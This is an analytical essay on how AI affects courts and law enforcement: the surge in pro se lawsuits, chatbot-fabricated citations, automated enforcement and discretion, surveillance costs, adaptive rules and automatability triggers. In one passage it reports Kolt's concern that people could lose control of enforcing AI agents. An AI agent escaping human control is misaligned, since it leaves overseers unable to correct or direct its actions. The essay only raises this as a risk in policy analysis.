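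Georgetown notes that filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. People who can't pay their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. By Georgetown's reading of the study's data, self-represented filings also rose 42% between 2008 and 2012, during and after the financial crisis, and their share went from 10% to 14%. If debt were driving the increase, simple cases would rise most because they involve poorer people, whereas the average patent holder earns $256,000.

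Some of the data count against this. People who fall behind on debts mostly become defendants, but the number of defendants without lawyers in federal courts fell. Self-representation also barely grew in the complex half of Shah and Levy's list, even though its largest types include Social Security disability appeals and claims for unpaid wages, which are not rich people's cases. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers in Social Security cases fell.

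Federal courts waive the filing fee for people who declare that they can't afford it, and the share of pro se cases with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. Applied to Cohen-Sasson's average of 4,152 pro se filings a quarter before and 6,423 after, those shares give:

with a waiver: from about 1,760 to 2,310, up 31%

without a waiver: from about 2,400 to 4,120, up 72%

Filings grew fastest among people who could pay the $405 filing fee. Hardship could still explain some of that growth, because a family can be short of money but too well off for a fee waiver. And if the share of cases filed without lawyers rose by four points around 2010, hard times can raise it without AI. Cohen-Sasson's trend for 2008 to 2022 shows the share rising by less than a tenth of a point a year, though that average could hide a temporary increase. After ChatGPT's release, the share rose by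 about three points a year. Hardship seems to have contributed to this rise, but too little to explain all of it.

The retreat of federal enforcement has stronger support as an explanation for the rise in pro se lawsuits, those filed without a lawyer. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new lawsuits and lost 70% of its lawyers. People whom an agency would once have protected had to sue for themselves. A court employee in Minnesota noticed a 50% rise in filings from around March 2025, and pro se cases rose by about 10,000 that year, the largest annual increase.

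Agencies' retreat from enforcement after the change of government in January 2025 can't explain the first 8,000 or so additional pro se cases, because filings had already risen from 23,210 a year to 31,478 by September 2024. It could explain part of the next 10,000, particularly in civil rights. The retreat and AI also combine to increase filings, since an agency's withdrawal gives people a reason to sue and a chatbot makes suing possible for those whom no lawyer will represent.

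Georgetown objects that Pangram is a black box, that Jabarian and Imas didn't test it on legal text, and that detectors in general wrongly flag non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. In one experiment, paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. The Stanford results support the general warning. The specific criticism of Pangram is weaker, because the 800 complaints from before 2023 tested it on legal text and presumably included some by non-native speakers. If Pangram missed AI text, the real share would be above 18%, which would help Shah and Levy's case. Georgetown also wrongly says that people without lawyers filed all 1,600 complaints. Because they didn't, the detector evidence is less relevant to pro se filing, which would have been a better objection.

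Georgetown also objects that the study blames poor people for straining the courts. It argues that their results have improved, since they lose less often and settle more often, and that companies use AI to file debt suits in bulk. The improvement is doubtful. Outright losses fell by six percentage points, but half of that drop was offset by a rise in dismissals, which also leave the plaintiff with nothing.

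The point about who creates the work is better than Georgetown makes it. Shah and Levy's figures imply that cases with lawyers on both sides rose from about 193,000 a year to 206,000. If the averages for docket entries in the first 180 days hold for all courts, the added paperwork is roughly:

pro se cases: (41,490 × 23.3) − (23,210 × 16.9) = about 570,000 more entries a year

cases with lawyers: (206,000 × 22.5) − (193,000 × 18.2) = about 1,120,000 more

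Cases with lawyers added about twice as many entries as pro se cases. An entry in a pro se case probably takes a judge longer, because judges must read the filings generously and work out what the person means. Even so, a court trying to reduce its paperwork would have to look at law firms as well as people using chatbots.

### Invented citations

Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. A judge or an opposing lawyer has to look up each citation, so a filing that took minutes to produce can take hours to check. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of rulings about such material. It held an estimated 712 rulings by the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

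Many of the offenders are lawyers. A California appeals court fined one lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 and another $7,500 that December (Daily Journal's *California's legal system is sleepwalking into an AI crisis*). In a criminal case, another court reversed an order that rested partly on invented legal authority. A federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from an insurance dispute for fictitious citations in three filings and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

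Courts have also warned and sanctioned litigants without lawyers, including workers suing their employers, for citing cases that AI made up. But sanctions are better suited to lawyers, who can lose their licences and clients and can be expected to know how to check a citation. Someone who qualified for a fee waiver can't pay a $10,000 sanction, and may not have known that a chatbot could make up a case.

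Defendants bear much of the cost of these lawsuits. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, describes a wave of suits against mortgage companies by borrowers without lawyers, full of fabricated citations and arguments that courts have long rejected. The company has to answer each suit, and a borrower who drafts them for free can keep filing more. This creates the same pressure to settle as a patent company's nuisance suit. But a patent company sues only when it expects to make money, while some of these borrowers sincerely believe the chatbot and won't drop the case even when they can't expect to make money from it.

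Software could catch many invented citations before a judge sees them. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes citations to cases that don't exist, names that don't match the cited case, wrong page references, misquotations, and real cases that don't support the point. A database lookup can find the first two. Finding the other three requires the text of the decision, and the last also requires some understanding of it. The paper introduces a test of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, with planted errors, to measure how well AI systems find each kind. A court could run the lookup when someone files and return the document with a list of the citations it couldn't find, which would help an honest litigant more than a fine would.

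### Disclosure rules, filing bans and easier reading

Most federal trial courts now require lawyers to state whether they used AI, according to Shah and Levy. The federal court for northern Texas recently adopted such a rule. In a voter fraud case there, defence lawyers disclosed that an AI tool had helped with parts of their briefs. The government's lawyers ran the filings through Pangram, an AI detector, and told the court that the case had become "defense by ChatGPT", according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026). One of the defence lawyers called this a label, not a fact, and said that they had turned to AI under time pressure after a colleague's medical emergency. If disclosure invites this kind of attack, fewer people will disclose. A judge also can't determine whether a brief is right just from knowing that AI wrote it.

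Courts can also stop a particular person from filing. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, ordered that any further filings from one litigant be "shredded without any additional notice", TechSpot reports. Such orders work on repeat filers but can't do much about a surge in which most flagged complaints come from people appearing for the first time.

Some judges welcome AI-drafted filings. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) describes Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado who spends most days reading papers from people without lawyers. Many of them can't afford a lawyer or have cases too small or too weak to interest one. Kim reports that Braswell and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, even if the surge adds to their work. Vera Scanlon, the chief magistrate judge in Brooklyn's federal court,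 has seen "better pleadings" and better-informed responses from people representing themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. She has also read a brief that seemed to make sense but cited cases that didn't exist.

These accounts are compatible with Cohen-Sasson's results, because judges can dismiss a bad claim more easily when the complaint states it clearly. Judges used to spend time working out what a handwritten complaint meant before they could decide whether the law offered any help, and AI may have shortened that step. If so, the number of docket entries overstates the extra work for judges.

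### Tribunals in Australia

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, hears complaints such as unfair dismissal. Claims are cheap to bring and many workers bring them alone, so it is more exposed to AI-drafted claims than a US federal court, which charges $405 to file. Its president, Adam Hatcher, has linked a rise in claims to AI tools. In *Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025), the tribunal rejected a claim that a worker had prepared with ChatGPT and filed more than two years after the job ended. The deadline was 21 days, and a lawyer would have noticed in the first conversation that it had passed.

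Cases brought by people without lawyers in the Federal Court of Australia rose 80%, from 477 to 861, but the court does not attribute the increase to AI. That caution is reasonable, because the court faces the same difficulty as Shah and Levy and has fewer cases to study. Australian figures could still help test whether cuts at US agencies explain the American increase. Those cuts can't send more Australians to court, so if such suits are growing at a similar pace in both countries, the cuts can't be the main cause. Economic hardship could be, since Australian households have also experienced it.

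### Why courts can't buy more judges

*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine, briefly closed to submissions in February 2023 after AI-written stories pushed the number it received to five times the usual level. Shah and Levy compare the magazine with the courts. A magazine can stop taking submissions or hire more editors, but a federal court may not refuse to hear cases, and only Congress can create more permanent judgeships. Congress last did so on a large scale in 1990. Each new judge also needs years of legal experience and the Senate's approval, so even if Congress acted tomorrow, help would come long after the filings.

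Pro se litigants' cases now generate about two and a half times as many docket entries in each court as before 2023, but so far cases are not taking longer. If judges aren't working longer hours, they must be spending less time on each document, or their clerks are doing more of the reading, or many of the new documents need little attention. The records can't show which. Shah and Levy expect a similar problem at federal agencies, which are defendants in many of these suits and can't easily hire more lawyers.

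Courts already use AI themselves for administrative and judicial tasks, mostly without attracting notice, according to The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). Saxena's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (2026) reports that over 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once, and that some state judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning. Shah and Levy write that current guidance forbids federal judges to draft opinions with AI.

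The best measurements come from work on default judgments in Los Angeles debt cases. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first checked 188 judgments that the court had already granted. In 4% the creditor should not have won, in 10% the amount was too high, and 32% contained errors that should have been corrected before judgment was granted. The AI system helped reviewers most where the law requires a long search through documents, reducing errors by up to 62% and review time by up to 34%.

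Even if a 34% time saving, the best result from one narrow task, applied to everything a judge does in these cases, the same staff could handle only about 52% more work, since 1 / (1 − 0.34) = 1.52. That would help, but it would not keep up with the 79% rise in pro se filings that federal courts have already seen. Courts' tools will improve, but so will litigants' tools, and anyone can start using a new chatbot the day it comes out, while a court has to buy it, test it and decide what it may do.

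Shah and Levy suggest sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, whom the courts themselves appoint, or to a new lower court that would sort the simplest ones mostly with AI. A sorting system could safely flag problems such as a missed deadline, a missing document or a claim that belongs in state court, and explain how to fix them. Rejecting a claim as implausible is harder to delegate to AI. Judges already dismiss about six in ten of these cases, so a system trained on past decisions could match their rulings most of the time by always recommending dismissal.

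## Arguments for and against enforcing every rule

Even with enough staff to act on every breach, courts and agencies should not necessarily do so. Opponents of full enforcement say patchy enforcement leaves room for mercy, mistakes and dissent. Supporters of full enforcement reply that people don't benefit equally from that room, because officials choose whom to let off and poor people can rarely afford to enforce their own rights.

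### Keeping some inefficiency on purpose

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should keep the other stages slow. They divide enforcement into surveillance, which detects a possible breach; analysis, which decides who is guilty; and action, which imposes the penalty. If cameras detect possible breaches, a person should check them, and if software also decides who is guilty, people should hear the appeals.

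Their reasoning starts from an assumption legislators could once safely make, that enforcing a law takes work. In their earlier experiment with speeding data, one hour's drive could produce more than 500 tickets on a route where police posted at most two cars a day. Unlike officers and judges, programmers also have to foresee every exception.

The paper gives two examples of how a city might keep people involved. In Modesto, California, a police officer named Steve Silva spent a few hours each day checking about 40 possible red-light offences and rejected about a fifth of them. Iowa City drafted an ordinance that would bar the city from using cameras, number-plate readers or drones for traffic offences unless an officer saw the offence and handed over the ticket on the spot.

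Only Iowa City's rule keeps the number of tickets near the level legislators expected. Silva's work removes errors, but a city that wanted ten times as many tickets could hire nine more people to do the same work. Reviewers may also stop looking closely. Hartzog and colleagues describe automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect the system is faulty.

They would rather build inefficiency into enforcement than write rules about which breaches to forgive, because such rules would be hard to change later. But when enforcement is inefficient, who gets forgiven depends on luck, whereas a published margin like New York's treats every driver alike. A published margin seems better where a breach is a matter of degree, while human judgment matters more where the circumstances vary too much to list.

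### Dissent and reform

People have sometimes changed laws by breaking them. Hartzog and colleagues cite Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, along with the security writer Bruce Schneier's view that social change sometimes requires lawbreaking. Kolt adds that under perfect enforcement, people might face penalties before they could challenge a law in court.

Open civil disobedience can work even when protesters are punished. Martin Luther King went to jail, and his arrests drew attention to the cause. But protesters must be able to break the law in the first place, and some technology prevents the act itself. The legal scholar Michael Rich, whom Hartzog and colleagues discuss, calls such designs "impossibility structures". One example is a car that won't run if the driver has drunk too much. Few people would object to that, but a messaging service that blocked messages calling for an unauthorised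 march would stop the protest before anyone saw it.

Quiet lawbreaking depends more directly on weak enforcement. Texas criminalised gay sex until 2003, but police rarely enforced the law against adults in private, so many gay couples could live together openly and their neighbours and relatives could get to know them. Under full enforcement, they would have had to hide or pay repeated fines. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Lawrence v. Texas*, a case that began when police entered a Houston apartment on a false report of a gun and charged two men. Reform therefore needed both years of tolerance and a prosecution that someone could appeal.

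Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that most lawbreaking is self-serving rather than dissent, and consists of fraud, theft, bribery and evasion that benefit the lawbreaker at others' expense. They are surely right about the proportions, but a few acts of disobedience can matter more than their number suggests. A better conclusion is that the argument from dissent is a strong objection to full enforcement of laws about speech, assembly and private life, but a weak one for laws against harming someone who hasn't agreed to it.

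### The case for treating everyone alike

When officials can't pursue every breach, they may choose badly which ones to pursue. Hartzog and colleagues concede this and quote the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who argues that police stereotypes do particular damage because of officers' authority. Unjustified traffic stops waste drivers' time, and hundreds of them alienate a whole community. Joh also notes that officers often use a minor traffic offence as a pretext to look for evidence of something else. Enforcing traffic laws with cameras would remove many of those stops.

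There is good evidence that officers' choices about whom to stop are biased. In 2020 Emma Pierson and colleagues published a study of nearly 100 million US traffic stops, comparing those made at the same time of day in seasons when it was light and when it was dark. Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers find it harder to see who is driving. A camera that photographs only the number plate can't be used to select drivers by race in this way.

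Kazeev and Phan make a more general case for applying rules uniformly, based on the rule of law. They describe this as predictable rules that bind both citizens and the state, without selective enforcement or arbitrary power. Observers can measure how uniformly a country applies its rules without agreeing on whether each rule is good. People can plan around a strict rule that applies to everyone, but not around an inspector's mood. They use this to argue that AI systems should not help people bribe officials or evade courts, which is a narrower claim than that the state should punish every breach.

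The argument about poverty concerns claims that people bring for themselves. An employer who underpays each worker by a few hundred dollars can keep the money, as can a phone company that overcharges each customer by $30, because no single claim would pay for a lawyer. If software made such claims cheap, the employer would have to pay. The difficulty of bringing these claims protects nobody who deserves it. Hartzog and colleagues are mainly concerned with the state's power over individuals, so someone could accept their argument about police cameras and still want wage claims to be as cheap as possible.

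### Whether bad rules would be rewritten

President Ulysses Grant told Americans in 1869 that no method of getting bad laws repealed was "so effective as their stringent execution". If he was right, the difficulty of enforcing bad rules keeps them on the books, because a rule that officials apply to one person in 50 gives the other 49 little reason to complain. Full enforcement would be painful for a while, but it would lead legislators to fix the rule.

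Illinois fits this prediction. Its legislature limited damages for fingerprint scans about eighteen months after the state's highest court counted every scan as a violation. But the damages threatened to ruin businesses, which have lobbyists. The people Robodebt pursued had much less influence, and it took a court case to stop the scheme. In Ontario, voters' anger led the province to remove the speed cameras without changing the speed limits, so drivers went back to breaking the same rule. Grant's method therefore seems to work best for people with political power, and legislators may respond by weakening enforcement instead of changing the rule.

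The two sides also disagree about whether enforcement by machines would be fairer. TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement* warns that enforcement could still fall hardest on marginalised groups, because people decide which laws to prioritise and whom to monitor. Chicago's traffic cameras support the warning. ProPublica reported in 2022 that households in mostly Black and Hispanic areas had received tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Cameras remove an officer's bias about whom to stop, but drivers' chances of getting a ticket still depend on where the city puts the cameras and how it built the roads.

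Kolt raises a deeper problem, the power of whoever controls the enforcing AI. Companies that develop AI agents could direct them to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business, and authoritarian governments could use them against political opponents. A ruler who needs thousands of officers has to keep their cooperation, and some may refuse, as Michigan's staff were reluctant to accuse people of fraud. Replacing officers with software removes that check. Kolt also thinks people could plausibly lose control of the agents, which might then enforce the law unpredictably.

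A state that detects every breach could choose to punish only some of them, though supporters of uniform enforcement usually picture it punishing all of them alike. If it punished selectively, nearly everyone would have a recorded offence that officials could use against them, which is worse than either patchy detection or uniform punishment. A proposal for automated enforcement therefore needs limits on who may search the records and who may drop a case.

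### How courts have restored lost friction

American courts have sometimes responded to cheaper police methods by making them legally harder to use. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police often need a warrant from a judge before they search. In "An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment" (2011), the law professor Orin Kerr argues that judges try to preserve the existing balance between police and suspects. He says they tighten the rules when a new technology makes it much easier to gather evidence, and loosen them when one makes it easier to hide evidence. In 1925, for instance, the Supreme Court let police with good grounds search a car without a warrant, because the driver could leave before a judge signed one.

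*United States v. Jones* (2012) is an example of tightening. Investigators suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner in Washington, D.C., of dealing drugs. Without a valid warrant, they attached a GPS tracker to a car he used and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but for different reasons. The majority relied on the physical intrusion of attaching a device to someone's property. Justice Alito, writing for four justices, relied on the length of the tracking. He wrote that in the past the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", since few investigations could justify the team needed to follow a car for four weeks. Justice Sotomayor noted that cheap tracking avoids two ordinary checks on police abuse, "limited police resources and community hostility".

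Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani put prices on this change in "Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" (2014). They estimated that five officers secretly following a suspect by car cost $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker costs $10 an hour if police use it for one day and 36 cents an hour if they use it for 28 days. For the 672 hours in Jones's case:

officers in cars = 672 × $275 = $184,800

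GPS tracker = 672 × $0.36 = about $242

Bankston and Soltani suggested that courts should be suspicious when a new surveillance method costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. GPS tracking over four weeks costs less than one seven-hundredth as much. In 2018 the Supreme Court extended protection to phone companies' location records and noted how cheap this kind of tracking is.

Requiring a warrant restores some of the limit that expensive enforcement once imposed, because police must convince a judge that there is good reason to suspect a particular person. This works for investigations that start with a suspect, but not as well for speed cameras, which watch every car on a public road. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private plaintiffs. Courts also act late, since police had used electronic tracking for years before *Jones*.

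### When more monitoring only adds work

*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) shows that detecting more breaches can fail to prevent more harm when the offender is a firm that changes its methods, contrary to what many arguments about full enforcement assume. In the paper's model, the regulator first commits to a detection technology, and the firm then decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and penalises the conduct, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign the conduct so that the regulator has to detect it again. The penalty is limited.

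The model has three possible outcomes. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose a firm earns $100,000 a month from a hidden charge until the regulator catches it and imposes a $300,000 penalty. Disguising the charge in a new form costs $100,000 and takes no time.

starting pays if $100,000 × months until caught > $300,000, which means more than 3 months

redesigning pays if $100,000 × months until caught > $300,000 + $100,000, which means more than 4 months

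| Months until caught | What the firm does | Cases for the regulator | Harm to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Redesigns every time | 1 a year | All year |
| 6 | Redesigns every time | 2 a year | All year |
| 3.5 | Stops once caught | 1 in total | 3.5 months |
| 2 | Never starts | None | None |

If AI monitoring cuts the time from twelve months to six, the regulator has twice as many cases and the firm pays more in penalties, but customers are no better off. Harm falls only when the time drops below four months. Jin and colleagues call this point a threshold of investment, and they describe the extra work the regulator takes on before reaching it as congestion.

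The firm can use AI too. If AI cuts the cost of redesigning from $100,000 to $20,000, the firm keeps redesigning whenever the regulator takes more than 3.2 months. A regulator that takes 3.5 months, previously fast enough to end the harm, would then be too slow.

Jin and colleagues also consider regulators whose staff must review every case that AI flags. Suppose 200 of 10,000 products break the rules and staff can review 1,000 cases a month. A tool that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful products produces 180 real cases and 490 false alarms, all of which staff can review. A more sensitive tool that catches 99% of the violations but wrongly flags 20% of the lawful products produces 198 real cases and 1,960 false alarms. If staff pick 1,000 of these at random, they will find only about 92 violations.

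These results come from a theoretical model, and no agency has yet measured its own threshold. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a legal article, applies a similar argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where offenders constantly change their methods. The argument applies less to speeding because drivers have few ways to change their methods, although some cover their number plates to avoid detection.

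The model is also a reason to be careful with the advice to keep some inefficiency in enforcement. If a regulator slows its work against a firm that can redesign, the regulator may end up with more cases and no less harm. The advice suits people who break a rule occasionally and would have little chance to adapt.

### Which legal rules survive cheaper lawsuits

Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, asks how AI will change the law itself by making lawyers more productive. The argument begins with the choice between settling and going to trial. Suppose a van explodes and its owner sues the dealer for $100,000. The owner thinks the chance of winning is 60%, the dealer thinks it is 40%, and a trial would cost each of them $25,000. The owner will accept any settlement above what a trial is worth, and the dealer will pay anything below what a trial would cost:

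the least the owner will accept = (0.6 × $100,000) − $25,000 = $35,000

the most the dealer will pay = (0.4 × $100,000) + $25,000 = $65,000

They can settle anywhere between these figures. If AI cuts each side's trial costs to $8,000, the owner wants at least $52,000 and the dealer will pay at most $48,000, so the case goes to trial. Cheaper litigation rules out a settlement only when each side rates its own chances higher than the other side does. If both thought the owner had a 50% chance of winning, they could still settle.

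Thompson then uses a theory that Paul Rubin and George Priest published separately in 1977. It concerns efficient rules, which for accidents are rules that make whoever can prevent them most cheaply responsible for doing so. Suppose the maker of a farm machine could prevent accidents for $20,000 a year and farmers could do so for $50,000. Farmers would save $50,000 a year by overturning a rule that made them responsible, while the manufacturer would save only $20,000 by overturning the opposite rule. If a legal challenge costs $30,000 and each side considers only the next year's savings, only the farmers will sue. People therefore keep challenging the inefficient rule until a court overturns it, and they leave the efficient rule in place. Priest argued that this happens even if judges decide at random.

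If the challenge had cost $70,000, nobody would have sued over either rule. Thompson therefore expects AI to help accident law improve faster, because people can challenge bad rules that used to be too expensive to fight. The effect on contract and property law is unclear, since AI also helps people write more complete contracts, which leave fewer disputes for courts.

The theory needs litigation to keep costing something, however. If a challenge costs only $10,000, the manufacturer will also find it worthwhile to attack the efficient rule. With judges who decide at random, the share of rules that are efficient in the long run is:

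challenges to each inefficient rule / (challenges to each inefficient rule + challenges to each efficient rule)

Suppose judges favour neither efficient nor inefficient rules. If an inefficient rule faces ten challenges a century and an efficient one faces two, the efficient rule will be in force 10/12 of the time in the long run, or 83%. If AI raises the number of challenges to 100 and 80, that share falls to 100/180, or 56%, and the rules change far more often. Judges who tend to favour better rules would reduce this problem, but the law would then improve because of their judgment, not because of the cost of suing.

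Thompson argues that frivolous suits don't affect how the law evolves, because the plaintiffs settle or drop them before trial. These suits still take up court time, which the settlement formula leaves out. The early data don't clearly support the prediction of fewer settlements. Among American lawsuits filed by people without lawyers that ended within 180 days, the share that settled rose slightly after ChatGPT's release, although AI may also have changed which disputes reached court.

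### Rules for each situation

In "The Death of Rules and Standards" (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett proposed a way to make full enforcement less harmful. A rule, such as a fixed speed limit, is clear in advance but fits some situations badly. A standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, can fit every situation, but drivers have to guess what a judge will later decide. Casey and Niblett expect software to combine the advantages of both. Legislators would state a goal, and a machine would work out what it requires in each situation and send people a simple instruction, which Casey and Niblett call a microdirective. A driver's dashboard might show a limit of 38 kilometres an hour near a school on a wet afternoon, and 64 on the same road at dawn on a dry Sunday.

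If microdirectives worked well, officials would have few harmless breaches to forgive, so enforcing every rule would do less damage. But legislators would have to state their goal precisely, including how many hours of delay they would accept to prevent one death, and they usually avoid saying such things in public.

Kolt objects that rules that adapt in real time lack the generality and publicity people expect of law, and would amount to arbitrary power. The driver with the 38-kilometre limit couldn't look up that limit afterwards. To contest a fine, they would need the machine's record of the weather, the traffic and its calculation. A city could reduce this problem by storing the limits and publishing the method, though few drivers could check the method.

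Businesses could also learn to exploit rules that adapt. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that respond to regulation written as computer code. Compared with fixed rules, ordinary adaptive rules reduced formal violations by 0.048 on the simulation's scale but consumer harm by only 0.008, and they did not reliably change how much conduct gathered right at the legal limit. Rules designed to resist gaming reduced harm by 0.025, about three times as much. These results suggest that updating a rule quickly is not enough if firms can predict the updates, but the size of the effects may not carry over to real markets.

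### Laws that wait until compliance is cheap

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Law and AI, looks at the cost of obeying the law. It predicts that AI systems will take over much of the work of complying with regulations, such as monitoring for incidents, filing reports and tracking changes in the law. It proposes "automatability triggers", clauses under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price.

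One example is a law against exporting AI models that would greatly help an untrained person create a pathogen. Human experts currently have to do much of the testing for this ability, and large companies can afford that more easily than small ones. Under the sample clause, the law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, cost at most $10,000 per model and produce a summary that people could check.

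If only 10 of 1,000 models were dangerous, a test that barely met this standard would flag about as many harmless models as dangerous ones, so the human check in the sample clause is essential.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a trigger could bring a law into force too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools to test for them. Officials would also find it hard to measure how much a tool saved. Automation can't remove some compliance costs, such as those of a mandatory six-month wait before a company releases a model. The law professor Paul Ohm expects AI to bring the cost of compliance close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of it to remain.

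The paper mainly concerns laws about AI, but the idea could help with other laws that have become cheap to enforce but remain expensive to obey. For example, a legislature could delay fixed damages for inaccessible websites until an approved tool could make most of the repairs cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that courts or regulators might presume that a firm has complied if it properly uses an approved tool. This presumption would give small businesses a defence against lawsuits filed in bulk, as long as the tool fixed the faults and several suppliers competed to sell it.

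### Whether institutions adapt

All these proposals need legislators, judges and officials who can carry them out. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey doubt that such people will keep that ability, arguing in "How AI Destroys Institutions" (2026) that AI systems erode expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from one another. They think these effects follow from how the systems work, so even well-meant uses weaken courts, universities and the press. In an enforcement agency, fewer employees might handle cases and learn from them, so fewer would notice when a rule was producing bad results.

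The opposing view is that institutions have adapted to new technology before and can do so again. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* argues that frustration with case-by-case enforcement should not automatically lead to broad new rules, because agencies can learn to recognise new forms of misconduct faster. But it also warns that agencies that fail to adapt risk becoming less relevant.

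In tests in Los Angeles, court reviewers using AI made fewer errors in debt cases, which is evidence against the claim that AI always makes institutions worse at their work. The tests can't show whether relying on AI erodes expertise, because the reviewers already knew how to read a debt file. Testing Hartzog and Silbey's prediction would require a longer study of reviewers who learned the job with the software and then had to find its mistakes.
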